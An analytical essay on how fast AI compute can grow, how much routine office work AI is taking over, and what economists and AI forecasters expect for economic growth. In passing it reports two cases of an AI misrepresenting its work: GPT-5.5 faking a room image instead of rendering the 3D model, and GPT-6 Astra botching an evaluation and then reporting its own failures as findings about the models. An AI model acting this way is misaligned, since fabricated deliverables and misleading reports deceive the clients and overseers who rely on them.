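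The two leading developers can get around this limit for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's compute, as the leading developer does in Dean's projection. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, a 20% share would reach 100% in the first half of 2029. Long before then, they would be bidding against Google, Meta and other buyers. Aschenbrenner's assumed growth of about 3.2-fold a year has the same problem, because it is also faster than the growth in chip sales.

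The record for power at a single data centre has been doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts its computing capacity at about 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, and an Epoch AI ranking from September 2026 listed its computing equipment at 946 megawatts. *AI data centers* also reports that it takes less than two years to turn empty land into a working data centre. Developers have therefore already arranged most of the power they will use in 2027.

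Electricity supply seems likely to start limiting growth in total compute in 2028 or 2029, and earlier in places with crowded grids. AI worldwide had roughly 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. OpenAI's compute has grown about a third faster each year than its power. If that held everywhere, compute growing 2.5-fold a year would need about 1.9 times as much power each year. At that rate, AI would need 156 gigawatts by mid-2028. The Information cites a projection from the consultancy McKinsey that demand from data centres could reach that level by 2030.

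Planned data centers suggest a slight slowdown. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest site had been doubling every seven months. If that continued, the largest site would have 5–6 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028. The largest one Epoch lists for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. Developers may still expand their plans, but they don't have long to do so because sites take around two years to build.

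Two other limits apply only to training runs, and both may take effect around 2027. Runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI argues that a run of more than about nine months isn't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Leading developers should reach nine months around 2027, with a likely range of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers used more chips at once.

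Training text is also running short. Nesov estimates that developers will have less of it than they want from 2027, and less than a quarter of the ideal amount for the largest run of 2028. They can repeat the same text several times, but each repetition teaches the model less. Nesov estimates that the 2028 run would be worth 30 times as much as the 2026 run with enough data, and perhaps 20 times as much without it. That would still be a large step, comparable to the one from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 of 2025 to its Mythos 5 of 2026. A commenter on the article replied that companies may have far more data than outsiders think, including images, video and code from their users. Models can also practice on problems with checkable answers, which doesn't require new text. A data shortage is therefore more likely to reduce the usefulness of compute than to stop developers from buying it.

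Analysts disagree about whether financing will limit the growth of computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plan to invest $50 billion in computing, announced in November 2025, when the company's annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. By August 2026 investors had committed nearly all of the money as debt, with about $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the main limit in the near term.

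Anthropic relied partly on other companies' credit to raise this money. Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Investors charged 8.5% interest on the other $4.5 billion of chip debt, which had no guarantee, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. The guarantors are suppliers that profit when Anthropic installs more chips, so this funding depends on their staying financially healthy.

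The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is now the main bottleneck. It made this claim when introducing a panel of executives from three smaller companies that rent out AI chips, and such firms may well find it harder to borrow than Anthropic, which has Google's backing. But the largest companies are also approaching a limit. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to fund any further growth in spending through rising income, new shares or debt. Finance seems likely to limit growth around 2028, when the trend would require nearly $3 trillion a year, or earlier if investors lose confidence.

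Local or political opposition is the hardest limit to put a date on, because it doesn't follow a trend. A large site needs permits and a connection to the grid, and residents and officials can delay both. Refusals in 2026 would mostly reduce the compute available from 2028. Developers can build elsewhere. For example, a site planned for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates is due to have 2 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. A national or international cap on compute, like the one the AI Futures Project now proposes, would be much harder to avoid and could limit growth as soon as it took effect.

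### What the two views predict for 2027 and 2028

In the most detailed forecast of fast growth, written for AI 2027, Dean projects 100 million H100 equivalents installed worldwide and $1 trillion of spending in 2027. Aschenbrenner expected a single cluster to draw 10 gigawatts in 2028. That is ambitious even by recent standards, since the largest cluster would draw about 6 gigawatts at the end of 2028 if the record doubled every ten months from Colossus 2's level.

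Narayanan and Kapoor make no comparable forecast of compute, but a forecast that fits their view is that customers will adopt AI too slowly to justify ever larger budgets, so spending will level off. The table compares that case with continued growth. It starts from about 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, assumes 2.5-fold growth in 2026, and does not subtract retired chips.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
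|---|---|---|---|
| Compute if spending grows 68% a year (H100 equivalents) | 50 million | 125 million | 310 million |
| Compute if spending stays flat from 2026 (H100 equivalents) | 50 million | 95 million | 160 million |
| Yearly spending if it grows 68% a year | $1 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| Yearly spending if it stays flat | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

Dean's 100 million for 2027 falls between the two cases, so the world could come within about 5% of that figure even if spending stopped growing. Total compute would be a poor test of the two views until late 2028. Spending is an earlier test, and the largest companies have to report theirs every quarter. If their combined capital spending in 2027 is about 70% higher than in 2026, the trend behind the fast forecasts will have continued. If it is less than about 20% higher, compute will still grow for some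 time, but developers will be relying on better chips and a larger share of total compute.

The size of the largest training run would be a more direct test if outsiders could measure it. If it grew fivefold a year from Nesov's estimate for 2026, it would reach about 6.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 2027 and 3.3 × 10²⁸ in 2028. Nesov expects about 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028, then only an 11-fold rise over the following three years.

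A slowdown like this would push back the dates in the fast forecasts more than it would refute them. The AI Futures Project itself expects growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. When it projected the AI 2027 scenario forward at the pace of progress seen in 2025, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence ran from late 2027 to mid-2029. With the slowdown included, it ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

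## How much routine cognitive work is AI taking over?

Extra computing power affects office jobs only if it leads to models that can do the work and employers then use them for it. Most forecasts of job losses start with routine cognitive work because earlier computers also automated that kind of work first.

### What counts as routine

The idea that routine work follows rules someone could spell out comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). By then computers had taken over much of the calculating and communicating that bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators used to do. Computers couldn't do other tasks, including some that most adults find easy, because nobody could write down the rules. The paper's examples include driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque.

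Language models learn from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules for a task. They can read a cheque. They can also answer a customer's rambling complaint, which no program could do in 2003. So a task can be non-routine by the old definition and still be easy to automate.

The jobs that people call routine have also changed. Software has had decades to take over the parts of bookkeeping that follow fixed rules, which leaves bookkeepers with problems such as a missing receipt or a payment that matches two invoices. A forecast that AI will take over routine office work is mostly about these remaining tasks, which need some judgment. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work by Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, includes a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either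 date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale was delayed past August 2027.

Whether AI takes over a task may now depend more on how easily someone can check the result than on whether someone can write down the rules. Models improve fastest on work that a computer can check, and an employer gains from delegating a task only if checking the result takes less effort than doing the task.

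### From a task to a job

A machine can replace a person without doing everything that person does. Autor and colleagues point out that cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions even though they can't verify a signature or make polite conversation. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

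Several things have to happen before AI's success on a test leads to a lost job. The model has to succeed often enough that checking its work is worthwhile. The employer has to connect it to the firm's records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. The time saved has to add up to whole jobs, which is harder when AI saves ten people an hour a week each than when it takes over all of one person's work. Then the employer has to cut staff instead of producing more. Suppose an agency with 100 translators hands 40% of the work to AI. It needs 60 people for the same output, but if lower prices bring in 30% more work, it needs 78.

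### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of ability. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports the task length at which the curve passes 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026.

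| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

The growth surprised even people who follow it professionally. In early 2026, a METR researcher thought the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. But in a later post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the researcher wrote that forecasts made only a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

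The 80% horizon matters more for routine work, and it has grown less. Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by about 40%. Putting Opus 4.6's two values into the formula gives b ≈ 0.6, which implies that the model would fail about 7% of ten-minute tasks. A firm that processes thousands of invoices a day could not accept that failure rate without checking the model's work.

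METR considers time-horizon readings above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short for the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had completed and timed only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so METR estimated the times for the rest. The time horizon's doubling time also depends on the starting year. It is 196 days from 2019, 131 from 2023 and 89 from 2024.

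In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed the 228 tasks and found another problem. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was under 4 minutes, was therefore on the easy part of the scale. But the correction doesn't support the sceptics' case, because the later growth was on the hard part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later.

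The larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR warns that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's capability index into time horizons, and some staff requests may have been impossible for anyone to complete. But even if he overstated the gap by a factor of five, the benchmark-based estimates would still be about seven times as long as OpenAI's figure and eight times as long as Google's.

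METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

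### Can AI deliver work that a client would accept?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI on complete freelance projects. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

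| Date | Best automation rate | Agent or model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Manus |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The Center for AI Safety published the mid-2026 figure in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic published the latest figure when it released Fable 5.2. Anthropic's table also gives about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the record is one model's result and doesn't yet represent the industry.

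A rise like this can change an employer's decision abruptly. Suppose a project takes a person 10 hours, checking the AI's version takes 1 hour, and a person redoes every rejected project from scratch. The expected time per project is then 1 hour plus 10 hours times the rejection rate. If 2.5% of the AI's projects are accepted, the expected time is 10.75 hours, so using AI wastes time. At 15.8%, using AI saves about 6% of the time, and at 41.3% it saves 31%. An employer who reasonably gave up on AI in 2025 therefore has good reason to try it again.

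Part of the improvement came from better testing conditions rather than better models. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, professional software and a second agent that criticised the work before submission. It also set a budget of $150 a project for Fable 5, compared with $50 for other models. These conditions are fair, since an employer could provide them too.

Checking AI's work is still expensive because AI can't yet do the checking well. When the Center for AI Safety replaced its human judges with an AI judge, the AI judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a room instead of rendering its 3D model. A judge can catch this only by opening the model.

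The Remote Labor Index (RLI) provides little evidence about bookkeeping or claims processing. Its projects include 3D design, architecture, video and audio, which few people would call routine, and it excludes work that depends on talking to a client or colleagues. Its results do cast doubt on applying time horizons outside software, because models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

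Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, judging them by the standard it sets for employees. The October round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would have rejected or revised every output. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models.

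*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A score of 82% doesn't mean that AI can do 82% of the job, because the unmet criteria may be the difficult ones.

The test also misses some automation. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If testers remove each task that AI masters, the results will keep showing that AI has mastered none. It would be useful to publish a list of the dropped tasks alongside the score.

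Few tests sample ordinary clerical work directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records and organises calendars. It reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and that each task took roughly 40 minutes. A broader test from Berkeley covers more than 1,500 tasks in 55 occupations, including finance and law. According to The College Fix's *Far from human level*, no model tested in 2026 got more than a quarter of the tasks right, and every model scored zero on the hardest level.

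### Does AI make people faster?

The most careful evidence on AI use comes from software development, which is only partly routine. In a 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. That mistake matters for any forecast based on people's estimates of their own productivity, as the AI Futures Project's partly is.

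METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the results understated the benefit. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, so they didn't take part or didn't submit the tasks on which they expected it to help most.

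This makes the original design hard to use, since it needs people who are willing to work without AI. METR's small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave everyone AI and varied the model instead. Participants tried to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to reach the level that others reached in 8 hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The models were released only months apart. But the pilot covered a single task, with a result that a computer can measure.

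Outside software, people use AI more often than before, but mostly for part of a job. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. OpenAI's researchers found that by mid-2025 more than 70% of consumer messages to ChatGPT were unrelated to work, and that writing was the most common use at work. Businesses that connect models to their own software delegate more. In Anthropic's 2025 data, they handed over whole tasks in about 77% of this use, compared with about half of the conversations in its chatbot. Much of this business use was coding. None of these figures measures what happened to the people who used to do the tasks.

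### Have jobs disappeared?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It sorted occupations by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen almost 20% from its peak by July 2025.

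Higher interest rates are the obvious alternative explanation for the fall in junior jobs. The Federal Reserve raised rates from near zero to above 5% between March 2022 and July 2023, just after technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared occupations within the same firm in the same month. If higher rates make a firm cut all its junior posts by 10%, but it cuts junior accountants by 22%, only the extra 12 percentage points count as a possible effect of AI. This comparison doesn't fully account for over-hiring, because a firm may have hired too many programmers in 2021 and not too many receptionists. But the pattern remained when they left out technology firms and computing jobs, which makes over-hiring a less convincing explanation for all of it.

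The timing still casts doubt on AI as the cause of weaker hiring of juniors. Adverts for software jobs began falling in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and few firms could have replaced juniors with the chatbots of early 2023. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found in a government household survey that unemployment had risen less among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when the internet arrived, and that some of the change had begun before the release.

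These results can all be right because the group in the payroll study is small. If 3 million Americans aged 22 to 25 work in the most exposed occupations, a 13% loss would be about 400,000 jobs, or roughly 0.2% of the labour force. That would barely change national figures, especially if many of these people found other work.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, customer-support staff and software developers. The survey identified who used AI, so they didn't have to infer it from occupations, and they linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared adopters with similar workers before and after chatbots arrived, they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.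 The data end in 2024, so they cover only about two years of chatbot use and provide little evidence about the effects of agents.

Call centres are probably the best early test, because the work is repetitive and language-based. In October 2026 the data firm Revelio Labs reported that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of those who left call centre work moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Yet the Philippine industry association counted about 60,000 more workers in contact centres and business services in 2025, according to The Straits Times. Both can be true if companies in rich countries are automating some calls and sending more of the rest to places where labour is cheaper.

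| Study | What it compares | Does this remove the effect of interest rates? | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Occupations within the same firm and month | Mostly | Firms may have over-hired in exposed jobs |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | AI users and similar non-users, before and after | Yes, if both groups face the same economy | Data end before capable agents |
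| Gimbel and colleagues | The present and earlier waves of technology | No | Too broad to show losses in small groups |
| Revelio Labs | Call centres before and after chatbots | No | Self-service websites and offshoring |

Overall U.S. unemployment rose from 3.6% in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 4.4% in December 2025. Higher interest rates alone could explain a rise of that size.

### How fast earlier automation removed jobs

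Occupations rarely disappear completely. The economist James Bessen found that of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation had eliminated only one by 2010, the lift operator. Others disappeared because demand fell or the technology they relied on became obsolete. But forecasts about AI can come true if occupations shrink greatly without disappearing, so partial declines are a better comparison.

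People who expect AI to change work quickly and people who expect it to do so slowly can both cite the history of telephone operators. Inventors had automatic switching by the 1890s, and AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, began installing it widely around 1920. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that when a city switched over, most of its jobs for young operators vanished quickly. Later groups of young women found other work, but existing operators were more likely to be in worse-paid jobs or out of work a decade later. Nationally the change was very slow, because AT&T converted one exchange at a time and the number of calls kept growing. The US telecoms industry still had about 421,000 operators in 1970. By 2003, according to Michael Cox and Richard Alm, it had 78,000.

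Bank teller jobs lasted longer. Bessen reports that cash machines cut the average urban branch from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them, which almost offset the loss (13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). Teller jobs declined seriously only after 2010, some 40 years after the first US cash machine, as customers moved to banking by phone and computer. The change in bookkeeping was milder still. By NPR's count in 2015, the United States had lost about 400,000 bookkeeping and accounting clerks since the spreadsheet appeared around 1980, and gained 600,000 accountants.

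The table shows each decline as a yearly rate, next to the rate implied by Amodei's forecast. If half the jobs disappear in five years, the yearly change is 0.5^(1/5) − 1, or about −13%.

| Group | Period | Total change | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bookkeeping clerks | 1980–2015 | About −20% | −0.6% |
| Call centre workers worldwide | December 2023 to autumn 2026 | −5.3% | −2% |
| US bank tellers | 2010–2023 | About −38% | −3.5% |
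| US telephone operators | 1970–2003 | −81% | −5% |
| US software developers aged 22–25 | Late 2022 to July 2025 | Almost −20% | −8% |
| Half of entry-level office jobs (forecast) | Five years | −50% | −13% |

### The pace the forecasts need

Amodei made his five-year forecast in May 2025, so three and a half years remain. If entry-level office jobs have hardly declined so far, they would have to shrink by about 18% a year to halve by May 2030. That is twice the rate of decline for young software developers, who are among the most affected workers measured, and nine times the rate for call centres.

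Entry-level jobs can shrink faster than whole occupations, however, because people don't stay in them for long. Suppose half of entry-level workers move on each year. A firm with 100 entry-level jobs then normally hires 50 people a year to fill them. If it hires 32 instead, it cuts those jobs by 18% without dismissing anyone. For the forecast to come true, employers would have to cut junior hiring by about a third and keep cutting it as the number of jobs falls. That would be severe, but it wouldn't require mass layoffs, and the payroll data on young workers look like a milder version of it.

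The employment studies also measure the effects of models much weaker than today's. Most of their data end in 2024 or 2025, when the best agent could complete at most 2.5% of the freelance projects in the RLI. The studies are therefore poor evidence of how a model that completes 41% will affect hiring, but they are evidence against the claim that large job losses have already begun.

The evidence fits a noticeable fall in junior hiring over the next few years better than it fits a loss of half of these jobs by 2030. It fits AI 2027 even less well, since that scenario has AI doing a quarter of 2024's remote jobs by October 2027, less than a year from now. To meet that date, employers would have to move far faster than they did in any of these earlier cases, using models that still fail Epoch's standard for its own staff.

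## Would capable AI make the economy grow much faster?

If AI takes over much of the work people now do, it could also speed up economic growth, but forecasts of how much differ enormously. The economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) expect the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. In a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth reaches about 18% a year once machines can do all work. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could bring growth of 30% a year or more.

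| Forecast | Growth per year | Size of the economy after ten years (now = 1) | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed economists | 2.5% | 1.3 | 28 years |
| Surveyed economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 1.4 | 20 years |
| Korinek and Suh, all work automated | 18% | 5.2 | 4 years |
| Aschenbrenner, after superintelligence | 30% | 13.8 | 2.6 years |

The rates apply to different conditions, so they don't all contradict one another. An economy could grow by 2.5% a year until machines can do everything and by 18% afterwards. The real disagreement is about the effect of very capable AI, because the surveyed economists expect only modest growth even when they assume it.

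### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and about 3% of the economists and AI experts invited finished it. The team had tried to recruit a group of well-known economists, such as Nobel prize winners, but only two of the 69 economists came from that group.

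Respondents estimated the chances of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs that make rapid but incremental advances | Years of research done in days, weeks or months |
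| Office work | Resolves most customer complaints | Could replace nearly all of a customer service team | At least as good as any bookkeeper or paralegal |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do so in any US home, as fast as people | Do household jobs anywhere in the world, faster than most people |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a human professional. The scenarios describe what AI can do, but firms might still not use it.

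Some of the capabilities in the slow scenario have arrived early. METR estimates that a model released in February 2026 could already complete half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours, though METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs. Robots are further behind. A separate panel that answered the same questions in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts.

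The next table shows the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth. "Expected" means the forecast without assuming any particular scenario.

| | 2025–2029, expected | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, expected | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

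(The paper's abstract gives around 4% for the rapid scenario in 2050, because it combines the economists with the AI experts.)

The forecasts for 2025–2029 are weak evidence about an economy with very capable AI, because they cover growth up to the beginning of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year. The forecasts for 2045–2049 are more informative, since firms would have had 15 years or more to adopt the AI of the rapid scenario. The economists still expect only 3.5% growth, less than the US average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973. They also expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth.

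The economists' main reason was that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars and shortages of power and chips. Karger and colleagues admit that the survey may have biased answers towards past trends by displaying historical data prominently next to the questions.

Some forecasts were much more extreme than the medians. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% a year or more in 2045–2049 if progress is rapid. One superforecaster gave a low-end forecast of −100% because they saw a 40% chance that AGI would lead to human extinction.

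### What the experts disagree about

Economists who make the same assumptions about AI can still forecast quite different growth. Karger and colleagues divided the variance (a measure of spread) in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into parts. About 84% was individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists made up about 16%, and nearly all of that was about how much the economy would grow in a given AI scenario. Disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3% of the total. By contrast, the economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become.

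The finding depends partly on how little growth the economists expect from capable AI. If there are two possible outcomes, the variance that comes from not knowing which will happen is

p(1 − p)d²

where p is the probability of one outcome and d is the difference in growth between them. The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and expected it to add about one percentage point to growth, which gives a variance of 0.12. The total variance was about 2.2, so the choice of scenario explains roughly 5% of it, which is close to the paper's own figure of 5.1%. If they had expected 18% growth in the rapid scenario, d would be about 15.5 and this part alone would be 29. The pace of AI progress would then explain most of the variance.

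The respondents may also have pictured different kinds of AI. The rapid scenario sets no upper limit on AI's abilities, so one economist could imagine AI that barely meets the description and another could imagine superintelligence. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it had a limited effect, since the written answers mostly described similar abilities. The survey is good evidence that economists disagree with one another about the effects of AI, but weaker evidence about why they disagree with Aschenbrenner, since his view hardly appears in the sample.

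### How bottlenecks limit growth

The main theoretical argument for modest growth is that the tasks AI can't do will limit the gains from the tasks it can. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks AI can't do weak links. Someone with a desktop computer has access to 100 million times as many transistors as people did in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

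The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. An elasticity below 1 means that two things are poor substitutes, like cooks and waiters in a restaurant. Suppose the economy needs two equally important kinds of task, A and B, with an elasticity of 0.5. Output is then

2 / (1/A + 1/B)

If A and B both start at 1, output is also 1. If AI does ten times as much of A, output rises to 1.82, and if it does a hundred times as much, output rises to 1.98. Even an unlimited amount of A can only double output, because B has not changed.

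If everyone who did A moves to B and is equally good at it, B doubles too and the limit rises to 4. The limit also depends heavily on how many tasks AI can do and on the elasticity. The next table shows both effects, holding the amount of the remaining tasks fixed.

| Share of the economy that AI makes unlimited | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
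| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The top row is close to an example from Jones's work with the economist Christopher Tonetti. Software makes up about 2% of US output, and according to Balsinde (2026), which summarises a talk on their model, unlimited productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2%. This is a good argument against expecting AI coding alone to transform the economy. If AI did 90% of all tasks, however, the limit could be anywhere from about twice to a thousand times today's output, so the argument is weaker against someone who expects that much automation.

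A bottleneck also limits the size of the economy more directly than its growth rate. If AI doubled output over ten years, growth would average 7% a year before slowing. That would be far below Aschenbrenner's 30%, but nearly three times what the economists expect.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure these effects in US data. They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mostly by moving tasks from people to machines. The gains build up over time because productivity at each newly automated task starts to grow at the machines' faster rate.

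Their model gives very different results depending on how fast automation spreads. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that the model can produce output only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, which assumes that everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). The blog's author expects growth of at least 30% a year by then because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes. Choosing between these forecasts requires a judgment about how soon AI and robots will do most tasks, which the model can't determine.

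### What would remove the limit

If machines could do both A and B, nothing would stay fixed and the limit in the example would disappear. This would require robots as well as AI, because much of the economy is physical work. People could then expand the economy by building more machines, without waiting for more workers. In a simple model of such an economy,

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

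Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and does work worth $50,000 a year, the economy reinvests half of its output, and 7% of the robots wear out each year. Growth is then 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.07, or 18% a year. If the same robot did only $20,000 of work a year, growth would be 3% a year. Full automation therefore makes very fast growth possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the machines also have to be cheap compared with what they produce. Land, energy and minerals could become the next bottlenecks.

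AI could also speed up research, which would make all machines better. Suppose technology doubles in ten years, and each further doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling lets AI do three times as much research per year, the next doubling takes only 6.7 years, and the one after that 4.4. In this model technology becomes infinite within 30 years, which is impossible but shows how strongly growth could accelerate. If each doubling lets AI do only 1.5 times as much research per year, the next one takes 13 years and growth slows.

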